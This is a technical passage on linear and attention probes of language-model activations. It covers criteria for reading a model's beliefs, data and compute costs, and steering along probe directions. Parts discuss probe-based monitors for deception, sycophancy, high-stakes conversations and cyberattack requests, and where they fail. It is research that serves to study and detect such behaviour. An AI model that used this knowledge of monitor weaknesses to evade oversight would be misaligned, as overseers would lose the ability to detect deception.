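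Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with whether there are chairs in the room before moving on to monetary policy.

Accuracy on easy questions can't show what a probe detects. Researchers need settled facts to label their data, and on those facts a probe for "most Westerners believe this" or "this is easy to verify online" would score about as well as a probe for truth.

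Coherence means that the readings fit together logically. If a probe's reading is high for "Paris is in France", it should be low for "Paris is not in France", and reversing the order of two statements joined by "and" should make no difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it can't be both, so the probe shouldn't give both statements a high reading. Coherence is not enough to show that a probe reads the model's own beliefs, because what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent.

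In earlier experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method whose published datasets contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, even if the training data included other negations. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

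For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is the same in affirmative sentences but has the opposite sign in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell the entries apart, and a penalty on large weights would make it weight them equally, with *w* = (1, 1). A true affirmative sentence then scores 2, but a true negated sentence scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a false one scores −1 + 1 = 0. Training on both kinds of sentence would move the weight to the first entry, so the probe would work on both.

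Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons, since a probe for truth is most valuable on questions that researchers can't answer themselves. They note some weak evidence against uniformity from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which used carefully built sets of simple true and false statements. The truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

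The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation in producing its output, which researchers test by changing the activations.

Later work suggests that narrow training data caused some of the early failures. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Bürger and colleagues that separated clear truths from lies with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The method needed some extra projection steps before the linear classifier.

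Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, so more varied data has not removed the problem found with negation.

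Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, studied negation in 16 models. They used contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The training requires the probe's scores for a statement followed by "Yes" and the same statement followed by "No" to add up to about one. They then checked whether the scores were consistent between harmful claims and their safe opposites.

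One control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This should make a probe less consistent if it responds to the meaning of "not", but not if it responds only to the presence of an extra word. Consistency fell in the models that had separated the claims well and stayed about the same in the others. The labels concern harm, though, so the result doesn't show that the probes track truth.

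A probe that predicts the model's output does not necessarily track truth. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses demanding tests, with pairs of topics held out of training and logical variants of the statements. But its probes predict the "True" or "False" that the instructions call for. When the model is instructed to deceive, that is the opposite of what it would otherwise answer.

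Probes that predict the final answer of a chain of thought have the same limitation, but an experimenter could still run a version of the coherence test on them. If the experimenter reordered the options and the model still chose the same answer, the probe should predict that answer's new letter.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a single run. For chains of thought, this is the most important gap in their criteria. One candidate is Bayesian updating, in which each new piece of evidence changes the probabilities by a definite amount. Boppana and colleagues' probe switched options after the chain of thought included the observation that the question was about Python 3, as a probe that reads a belief should. If it had switched because the reasoning merely repeated one of the options, it would more likely have been responding to the words themselves.

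## What each probe costs in data and computation

Checking a probe against token embeddings, an untrained model and a weaker model means training it four times, so the data and computation needed for training also limit how carefully an experimenter can test it. A small attention probe mainly needs training examples, tuning and storage. Running it adds almost no computation if the language model is already running.

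### Counting parameters

Suppose each activation has *d* entries and each question has *C* options. A linear probe then has *dC* + *C* parameters, and an attention probe with *H* heads has *Hd* + *HdC* + *C*. DeepSeek-R1's activations have 7,168 entries, so with four options the counts are:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear, on one token or the mean | 28,676 |
| Attention, one head | 35,844 |
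| Attention, eight heads | 286,724 |
| Attention, ten heads after a two-layer network of width 100 | about 732,000 |

The last row is the design that Kramár and colleagues used on Gemini, resized for this example.

A one-head attention probe has only a quarter more parameters than the linear probe, so its size alone gives little reason to expect it to need much more data. McKenzie and colleagues tested a softmax probe with a single direction, and so no extra weights, but it still needed more training data than the mean-pooled probe.

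Even the linear probe is large enough to memorise a typical training set. A linear classifier on activations with *d* entries can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to *d* + 1 examples, unless the activations line up in a special way. With 7,168 entries and one token per question, it could fit random labels on all of the roughly 4,750 training questions in Boppana and colleagues' study.

### Why 500 chains are 500 examples

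The 50,000 activations in the Gemma 3 27B experiment came from 500 chains of thought, and the 100 from each chain share a question, a subject and a label. Suppose that 30 of the questions are about chemistry and A happens to be correct in 20 of them. A probe can get two thirds of these right by detecting chemistry and choosing A. The data would contain 3,000 chemistry activations, but they would come from only 30 questions, and 20 out of 30 would not be surprising for a fair coin.

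The same mistake can make a chance result look significant. Suppose a probe scores 52% on two-option questions. With 50,000 independent tests, the standard error would be 0.22 percentage points, putting the score about nine standard errors above chance. With 500 tests, the standard error is 2.2 points, so 52% is consistent with guessing.

The right number depends on how similar the results within a chain are. If *N* chains each have *m* tokens, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two tokens from the same chain, then

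effective number of examples = *Nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With 500 chains of 100 tokens, the effective sample size depends on ρ, the correlation between tokens in the same chain. It is 500 if ρ is 1, 990 if ρ is 0.5, and about 4,600 if ρ is 0.1, which is still less than a tenth of the 50,000 tokens. Since the label never varies within a chain, 500 is the safe number to use.

Training on the additional tokens still helps the probe ignore parts of the activation that change from word to word while the label stays the same. But an experimenter limited to 50,000 activations would learn much more from ten tokens in each of 5,000 chains than from 100 tokens in each of 500.

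Random prefixes don't add independent examples. Boppana and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data, so their probe may have seen about 95,000 different prefixes, but these prefixes came from about 4,750 questions. With 528 test questions, the probe's 87.98% accuracy has a standard error of at most 1.4 points, however many positions the researchers averaged over.

### How accuracy grows with data

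McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for high-stakes conversations to convergence on training sets of different sizes. The mean-pooled probe did best on the small sets. The attention and softmax probes overtook it only above a certain amount of data, which the researchers show on a graph but don't state as a number. The full training set had around 8,000 synthetic examples.

This is probably because a probe that learns which tokens to weight has more ways to overfit a small sample. If a hospital's name occurs only in three high-stakes examples, an attention probe can learn to give that name most of the weight. A mean-pooled probe can also learn to use the name, but the name's influence is limited to its share of the average.

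McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models as text classifiers on the same data as their small probes. They found that the probes were about as sample-efficient as Llama-3.2-1B and more sample-efficient than Llama-3.1-8B.

Applying these curves to the final answer of a chain of thought would be risky, because the evidence for high stakes is often spread over a whole conversation, while a probe that must find a few informative tokens among thousands might need more examples. Boppana and colleagues report no results for smaller training sets, so it's unclear whether an attention probe could have succeeded with the 500 questions used for Gemma 3 27B.

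Labels for the model's final answer take unusually little work to collect, because the model produces them when it finishes its reasoning. A probe for whether the answer is correct needs an answer key, and a probe for the user's age needs someone to annotate the conversations.

A few examples from the target setting can improve a probe more than many from elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, then for another 20 passes on conversations from the datasets used for testing. As few as 32 of these examples noticeably improved the average AUROC. With more, the probes overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though the comparison favours the probes because Llama received no extra training. Even with 256 of these examples, a probe trained on both them and the synthetic data beat one trained on them alone.

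The 32 conversations were also balanced, with 16 in each class. If only 1% of a company's conversations are high-stakes, a random sample of 32 has a 72% chance of containing none. Finding 16 would mean labelling about 1,600 conversations, unless the company had a way to search for likely ones. When one class is rare, the number of examples in that class is a better guide than the total to whether a dataset is large enough.

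### Sensitivity to training settings

The full results of the search that Boppana and colleagues ran over training settings show how much an attention probe depends on them. The table gives the average accuracy at the best layer for each combination:

| Learning rate | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.94% | 86.13% | 87.98% |
| 0.0001 | 76.19% | 79.15% | 79.48% |
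| 0.00001 | 25.52% | 25.53% | 25.49% |

The three scores at the lowest learning rate are almost identical, which suggests the probes had barely begun to learn. Twenty passes in batches of 64 questions take about 1,500 steps. If the researchers used AdamW, which typically changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, no weight could have moved much more than 0.015.

The best result used the highest learning rate and the lowest weight decay that the researchers tried, so a wider search might have found a better probe. For the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, they used a learning rate of 0.005 and ten passes, and they report no search over these values. This makes the probes' failures at many layers of the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models harder to interpret. Retraining the probes at those layers from several starting points would take little computation.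 If different layers failed each time, the cause would be the probes' training rather than the models.

The 100 training runs that Kramár and colleagues made for each probe show how much the random starting point, or seed, matters. These are the overall errors on the test data for two of the probes:

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
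| Linear, mean pooling | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The random seed hardly matters for the linear probe. The best attention probe had about half the error of the typical one, but the validation results didn't show which one it was, and choosing a seed using the test data inflates the score. Training an attention probe once therefore doesn't show whether the result is typical, and even training it 100 times recovers only a small part of the possible improvement. Across all the designs, choosing the seed on validation data lowered the error by 0.8 points on average (median 0.3), much less than changing the design did.

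Poor training settings can also hurt linear probes. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 12 public datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944 on the same datasets. They attribute the gap to using training settings tuned for much larger probes. The linear probe's scores also varied more with the random seed than the attention probe's did. This supports their explanation, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty should reach the same solution from any starting point.

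The linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 may have lost accuracy in the same way, but a loss of 0.13 in AUROC would not bring an almost perfect probe down to near chance.

### Reusing a probe

Reusing a probe on new questions can save data. Boppana and colleagues tested whether their MMLU probes would do better on GPQA-Diamond after further training on 19 of its questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 67.77% to 67.78% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 50.74% to 50.95% for GPT-OSS 120B, so they used the original probes for the rest of their analysis.

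However, the extra training used a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that had left the MMLU probes at chance after 20 passes through thousands of questions, so the probes' weights probably barely changed. The experiment doesn't show that 19 examples from a new dataset are useless. The gains from 32 high-stakes conversations suggest that the 19 examples might have helped at a higher learning rate.

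The reported accuracy without retraining may also be slightly too high, because it comes from the layer that did best on the GPQA-Diamond test questions. For DeepSeek-R1 that was layer 39, but someone with no labels for the new questions would have to use layer 32, which did best on MMLU.

Moving a probe to a new language model is harder, because the entries of an activation mean different things in different models, and the activations may not even have the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing each activation through its relation to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. For an example *x* and an anchor *a*ₖ, the new coordinate is the angle between their activations:

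*r*ₖ = arccos[ *g*(*x*)·*g*(*a*ₖ) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*ₖ)‖) ]

Here, *g* joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector. Both models process the same anchors, so coordinate 17 measures an example's similarity to anchor 17 in both. With 300 anchors, a linear probe with a yes-or-no label has 301 parameters, whatever the model's width or depth. The new model only has to process the 300 anchors once, and this requires no new labels.

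Bakker and Louizos tested transferring probes between models, using trivia questions and safety labels on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and mathematics on a second group of four models. They report that transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC advantage over chance. Results varied a lot between tasks. For predicting the correct answer to two-option MMLU questions, the AUROC was 0.962 on the same model and 0.959 after transfer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, keeping only 58% of its advantage over chance. They also found that transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the new model works well, so an experimenter still needs some labels to check the result.

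These probes read either the last token of the prompt or an average over many tokens. The method needs fewer labelled examples for properties that a single vector can capture, but the experiments don't show that it can track an answer through a chain of thought.

### Storing the activations

The amount of storage depends mainly on how many tokens the experimenter keeps. As an illustration, suppose that 5,280 chains of thought have 2,000 tokens each, and that each activation has 7,168 entries stored in two bytes each. One layer then takes

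5,280 × 2,000 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 151 GB

Storing activations from one layer takes 76 MB for one token per chain, 2,000 times less than for every token. Across all 61 layers of DeepSeek-R1, it would take about 4.6 GB for one token per chain and 9.2 TB for every token.

A linear probe on a fixed token needs only one saved activation vector per chain of thought at each layer. So does a probe on the mean of the whole chain, because the experimenter can add up the activations as the model produces them and save only the average. But a linear probe trained at every position needs the activations for every token, which take up 151 GB per layer, the same as for an attention probe. The comparison on DeepSeek-R1 used this kind of linear probe, so the linear probe had no storage advantage there.

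Training a linear probe on a random sample of ten tokens per chain reduces storage to 0.76 GB per layer and would lose little information, since tokens from the same chain are so similar. Ridge classification doesn't need to store individual activations. Its solution depends only on two sums over the data, one of the products of every pair of entries and one of the products of each entry with the label. For 7,168 entries, the larger sum has about 51 million numbers, or 206 MB at four bytes each, regardless of the number of tokens. An attention probe has no such shortcut, because the weight of each token changes throughout training, so every pass has to process the whole chain again.

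Storage at this scale is inconvenient but manageable. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. At the same rate per gigabyte, 9.2 TB would cost at most about $220 a month. Once the activations were available, training their probes took up to two hours on one 40 GB GPU.

Producing the activations is the more demanding step. Boppana and colleagues generated DeepSeek-R1's responses through a commercial service. Such services normally return only text, so the researchers would have had to run that text through their own copy of the model to collect the activations. Even at one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up 671 GB, more than eight 80 GB GPUs can hold. Both single-token linear probes and attention probes require this step.

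The activations for a prompt of 900,000 tokens would take up 12.9 GB per layer at the same width, so a GPU with 80 GB could hold only six layers. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The activations didn't fit into their accelerators' memory, so they had to write software that moved batches in and out of memory during training and mixed long prompts with short ones in a fixed rotation. Training took 22 times as much computation as on short prompts alone.

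The extra data and computation improved accuracy very little. The overall error was 2.38%, against 2.53% for a design found by AlphaEvolve that trained only on short prompts. Memory is less of a problem when the long texts are chains of thought. At the 30,000-token limit for DeepSeek-R1's responses, one chain takes 0.43 GB per layer, and a batch of 64 takes 28 GB.

Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when the probe reads one layer, because this makes trying different designs much faster. They contrast this with an Anthropic project whose probes read many layers. The researchers there preferred to recompute the activations during training because storage and loading times grow with the number of layers.

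### Running an attention probe token by token

Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its score as a model writes without processing the earlier activations again, even though each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Scoring every position of a 2,000-token chain therefore requires processing 2,000 activations, compared with about 2 million if the score were recomputed from scratch at each position.

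For one head, let *s* = *q*·*x* be the attention score of a token before the softmax, and let *u* = *v*·*x* be the value the probe reads there. After *n* tokens, the probe stores the weighted average of the values, *A*ₙ, and the sum of the exponentials, *Z*ₙ = exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ). When the next token arrives, the probe computes:

- *Z*ₙ₊₁ = *Z*ₙ + exp(*s*ₙ₊₁)
- β = exp(*s*ₙ₊₁) / *Z*ₙ₊₁
- *A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + β(*u*ₙ₊₁ − *A*ₙ)

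Each new token moves the average *A* towards its own value by a fraction β of the gap, where β is the token's share of the total weight *Z*. Suppose the first two tokens have attention scores of 0 and values of 1 and −1, so *Z* is 2 and *A* is 0. A third token has a score of 2 and a value of 3. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, *Z* becomes 9.39, β is 0.787, and *A* becomes 0.787 × 3 = 2.36. Computing the softmax over all three tokens gives the same answer, and the probe can now discard the third activation.

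In practice, *Z* can become too large for a computer to represent, so the probe stores its logarithm, ℓ. If *m* is the larger of ℓₙ and *s*ₙ₊₁, the update is

ℓₙ₊₁ = *m* + log[exp(ℓₙ − *m*) + exp(*s*ₙ₊₁ − *m*)]

and β is exp(*s*ₙ₊₁ − ℓₙ₊₁). None of these exponents is ever above zero, so nothing overflows.

A head with a yes-or-no label stores only two numbers, *A* and ℓ, whatever the length of the text. With four options, it stores five numbers, because the options share one set of weights but have separate averages. The same calculation gives the probe's reading at every position in a single pass, so an experimenter can plot how a belief changes. The maximum of rolling means can be computed similarly if the probe also keeps the scores in its current ten-token window. This method doesn't work for a probe with several layers of attention, because a new token changes the inputs to the later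 layers.

### Cheaper than what?

McKenzie and colleagues estimated the computation needed to classify a conversation with a probe or with a language model that reads the text:

| Method | Operations per token | Relative to the attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 8,192 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 16,384 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | 120,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 980,000 |
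| Gemma-3-12B | 24 billion | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 8.5 million |

The paper's claim that probes need about a million times less computation refers to the comparison with medium-sized language models, whose accuracy was similar to the probes'. In the language models' figures, a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, but in the attention probe's figure they seem to count as one. Counting them the same way would halve the ratios, which makes no practical difference.

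A more important assumption is that Llama-3.3-70B is already running to answer the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. If an experimenter has only the text of a conversation, obtaining the activations takes the full 140 billion operations per token, and the probe has no computational advantage over asking the same model for its judgment.

The probes used less computation than the language models but were less accurate than the best of them. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. On cyberattack requests, the Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests had an overall error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. They estimated that the probe used less than a ten-thousandth of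 the computation the language models did. This saving is smaller than the one McKenzie and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the Gemini probe contains a neural network, which gives it many more weights than their probe.

Both groups ran the probe on every input and sent only the uncertain cases to a language model. McKenzie and colleagues matched the performance of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B while using it on 40% of the conversations. Kramár and colleagues report a lower error than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the computation, although the uncertainty is large enough that Flash alone could have the lower error.

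Tracking an answer through a chain of thought takes many readings of the same text, so the relevant figure is the total computation for all of them. Suppose a chain of 2,000 tokens has 100 paragraphs, and the experimenter wants a reading after each one. With forced answering, the model processes a short prompt and produces one token each time. If the prompt has ten tokens and the model reuses its earlier computation, 100 readings take about 1,000 extra tokens, half the length of the chain. A chain-of-thought monitor that starts again from the beginning each time would process about 101,000 tokens. A yes-or-no attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B could read all 2,000 positions with less than a thousandth of the computation the model uses for a single token.

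Forced answering, however, needs no training data. Generating 5,280 chains of 2,000 tokens to train a probe takes 10.6 million tokens, about as many as forced answering would use on 10,000 chains at 100 readings each. If the experimenter wants a reading after every token, forced answering would use that many on about 500 chains. A study of a few hundred questions would therefore use more tokens with an attention probe than with forced answering, unless the training chains already exist.

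Running a reader model takes about as much computation as running the language model it copies. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B uses 16 billion operations for each activation it receives and the same for each token of the question and answer. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running, because it also involves working out how to change each weight. One pass through 10.6 million activations would therefore take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or around 20 minutes on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is practical for a single experiment. McKenzie and colleagues needed about two hours to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B as a text classifier on their synthetic data. Training a probe took up to about the same time, but on a slower GPU.

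A full copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need another 671 GB of memory just to store its weights, and several times more for training. Large classifiers aren't necessarily easier to train, either. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, changing how many batches they combined before each update moved the AUROC on one dataset from below 0.7 to about 0.9. However, a reader model can reduce labelling, since a small probe needs a new set of labelled examples for each property.

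## Steering with what the probe has learned

An experimenter can also use a probe's weights to steer a model. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces an activation *x* with *x* + *c*·*w*, where *w* is a direction taken from those weights and *c* sets the strength. Later layers process the altered activation, and the experimenter compares the output with that of an unsteered run.

Adding *c*·*w* to an activation raises the score of a linear probe with weights *w* by *c*‖*w*‖². The model's output may not change at all, though, because the later layers may not respond to *w*. A direction that classifies well therefore needs a separate test of how well it steers the model.

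Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, ran such a test on LLaMA-7B. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head and steered only the heads whose probes were most accurate. They added *α*·*σ*·*θ* to the output of each of these heads at every token of the answer, where *θ* is the direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and *α* sets the strength. The addition is the same each time, so it takes almost no computation, and an experimenter could build it into the model's weights.

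The test questions came from TruthfulQA. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" scores zero.

| Direction added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Mass-mean | 42.3% |

The researchers tuned the strength separately for each direction, so stronger steering alone doesn't explain why the mass-mean direction worked better. But it also had the side effect of changing the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text more than the probe weights did, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.27 compared with 0.06.

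Probing more heads at once didn't improve steering either. A single probe on all the heads was slightly more accurate than the best single-head probe (84.4% against 83.3%), but steering all the heads scored only 35.4%.

### Why a good classifier can steer badly

Marks and Tegmark explain how logistic regression can miss the direction that the model uses. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 1) to an activation and a false one subtracts it. An unrelated feature also changes the second entry, for example by adding 3 if the statement is about chemistry and subtracting 3 if it isn't. A true statement about chemistry then has the activation (1, 4), and a false one has (−1, 2).

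The first entry separates true from false perfectly, so logistic regression finds the direction (1, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the false chemistry statement gives (1, 2), which no statement in this example would produce. Adding the mass-mean direction, (2, 2), instead gives (1, 4), the activation of a true chemistry statement. The later layers are more likely to respond properly to the kind of activation they normally receive.

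With enough data and the same spread in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ(yes) − μ(no))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This is good for classification, because quiet directions contain little noise, but the model may not use them.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how far this can go when a probe has no penalty on large weights. They studied probes that predict a number. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight of a ridge probe is

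covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the penalty. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 10 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.1 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the useless component. If λ/*n* is 1, the weights become 0.099 and 0.001.

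The researchers then trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict a person's year of birth from the last token of the name. To test a direction, they took the activation for one person and replaced its component along that direction with the component from another person. A direction that the model uses should move its predicted decade of birth towards the second person's. They compared the probes with a direction that they had trained on the outcome of such swaps:

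| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge, penalty chosen by the effect of the swap | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the swaps themselves | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty had the lowest reading error, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing. It also did much worse on new people, so an ordinary held-out test would have raised suspicion. But in a small transformer trained on the Mess3 process, the probe without a penalty predicted held-out data about ten times as well as the ridge probe, and steering with it still had virtually no effect.

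Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the output. In their formula, as the ridge penalty λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, which for a yes-or-no label is the mass-mean direction. In Llama, though, steering got worse again when the penalty was too large, so the mass-mean direction may not be the best choice either, although the experiment covered only one language model and a numerical target.

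### How far mass-mean directions move a model

Marks and Tegmark tested their explanation on Llama-2 models with statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The prompt asked whether each statement was true or false. They added a direction to the activations at the end of the statement, where swapping activations between prompts had already been shown to affect the answer, and measured *D*, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The normalised indirect effect (NIE) for making false statements look true is

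(*D* for steered false statements − *D* for false ones) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false ones)

If *D* is −0.6 for false statements and 0.2 for true ones, and steering raises *D* for the false statements to −0.2, the NIE is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap.

The table shows results for directions from two training sets. One contains statements about cities, and the other contains nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token.

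| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The researchers report that mass-mean directions did best in seven of eight conditions, although all the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Their advantage was much larger in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 70-billion-parameter one.

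Some of the difference between the logistic and mass-mean directions may come from the length of the step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would take the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe's own score. If the logistic direction is at an angle φ to the mass-mean direction, its step is cos φ times as long as the mass-mean step, or 26% as long at 75 degrees. Li and colleagues' separate tuning suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

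The direction in the bottom row of the table came from text with no truth value and classified truth poorly, yet it steered well, so a direction that steers well may still be mislabelled. Among the Spanish statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so pushing the model towards "likely" could also push it towards "TRUE". More generally, *LocUS* (2026) points out that a mass-mean direction contains every difference between the two classes. If the true statements in the training data are more often about Europe, steering will also push the model towards Europe as a topic.

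### The steering vector in a small attention probe

The claim that attention-based probes provide no steering vector is wrong for the small ones. A one-head attention probe has a query vector *q*, which sets the weight of each token, and a value vector *v*, which sets what the probe reads there. Suppose an experimenter adds *c*·*v* to the activation of every token. The attention score of token *j* becomes

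*q*·(*x*ⱼ + *c*·*v*) = *q*·*x*ⱼ + *c*(*q*·*v*)

Adding *cv* to the activation at every token changes all the attention scores by the same amount, so the softmax weights *a*ⱼ stay the same. The value at each token rises by *c*‖*v*‖², and since the weights sum to one, the probe's output rises by the same amount. The vector *v* is therefore a candidate steering vector, just as the weight vector of a linear probe is.

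The argument extends to the designs with more outputs or heads. The position bias in EleutherAI's version makes no difference, because adding *v* doesn't change it. With several heads, the sum of their value vectors replaces *v*. With four options, adding the value vector for option A might also raise the score for B, so a better candidate is A's vector minus the average of the other three.

An experimenter can raise the score more efficiently by changing each token differently. Let *s* be the probe's score without its constant *b*. Changing *x*ⱼ affects both the value at token *j* and the weights of all the tokens. Adding up these effects gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to *x*ⱼ raises the score fastest:

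*a*ⱼ[*v* + (*v*·*x*ⱼ − *s*)*q*]

The factor *a*ⱼ concentrates the change on tokens that already have high weight. The second term raises the weight of tokens whose value is above the average *s* and lowers the weight of the others. Both depend on the rest of the text, so the best change varies by token and context.

In the earlier example of one informative token among 260, *q* was (8, 0) and *v* was (0, 1). Suppose the informative token has the activation (1, −1), which means the model believes the answer is B. Its weight is 0.92 and the score *s* is −0.92, so its gradient is about (−0.59, 0.92). A small change along the gradient raises the score about 18 times as much as a change of the same total size that adds a multiple of *v* to every token.

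However, part of that gain is useless for steering. The −0.59 reduces the marker that makes the probe attend to this token, so the probe gives less weight to the evidence for B, but the evidence itself doesn't change. The model may not use the same marker. An experimenter who wants to change the belief could drop the *q* term and add *v* to each token in proportion to *a*ⱼ. The *q* terms cancel when the gradients are summed over all the tokens, leaving only *v*, so *v* is the best direction for adding the same vector to every token.

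### Probes with no fixed direction

Kramár and colleagues' probes apply a neural network before the attention step, which removes this guarantee. Suppose the network computes the absolute value of an activation's first entry. Adding 1 to that entry raises the output from 2 to 3 if the entry is 2, but lowers it from 2 to 1 if the entry is −2. No small fixed change to the entry raises the score in both cases.

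A reader model is even further from having a fixed direction, because it passes the activations through many layers and its output depends on the question. But an experimenter can still calculate a gradient. In the desert example, the experimenter would ask the reader which option the model favours, calculate how each activation affects the probability of "B", and move the activations a small step in the direction that raises that probability. The original model would then continue from the altered activations. Li and colleagues note that steering along a linear probe's weights amounts to one gradient step of this kind. That step has the same direction every time, whereas a reader model needs a new calculation for each text.

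The main risk is that a change could alter the reader's answer without altering the model's belief. Many changes could do this when the reader has billions of weights, so a rise in the reader's probability of "B" isn't evidence that the steering worked. That evidence can only come from the original model's output.

The experimenter could also use the reader to make an ordinary steering vector. The reader would label many activations as favouring A or B, and the difference between the two groups' averages would be a mass-mean direction. The same approach works with a small attention probe, whose attention weights could also be used to weight each token in the averages. This would combine learned attention with the mass-mean method, which has steered best in most tests.

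### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three of the directions from their detection experiments: mass-mean and logistic regression with mean pooling, and the value vector of the attention probe. They chose a block of five neighbouring layers for each behaviour and fitted a new direction at each layer. A coefficient of +1 was meant to move the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it.

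They measured two effects. For the first, they steered the tokens of a transcript that didn't show the behaviour, then asked the model whether the transcript showed it. They calculated the NIE as before, with "YES" and "NO" in place of "TRUE" and "FALSE". For the second, they steered every token while the model wrote a reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply showed the behaviour.

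On datasets that differed from the training data, the NIEs were:

| Test set | Coefficient | Mass-mean | Attention | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar (deception) | +1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| AI Liar (deception) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Roleplaying (deception) | +1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Roleplaying (deception) | +2 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Anthropic conversations (high stakes) | +1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
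| Anthropic conversations (high stakes) | +2 | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Arithmetic (sycophancy) | +1 | −0.92 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic (sycophancy) | +2 | 0.40 | 0.77 | Within 0.07 of zero |

Mass-mean ranked first on deception and high stakes, followed by attention and then logistic regression. Attention ranked first on sycophancy. The attention probe's value vector is therefore usable for steering, and it beat the logistic direction on all four test sets at +2.

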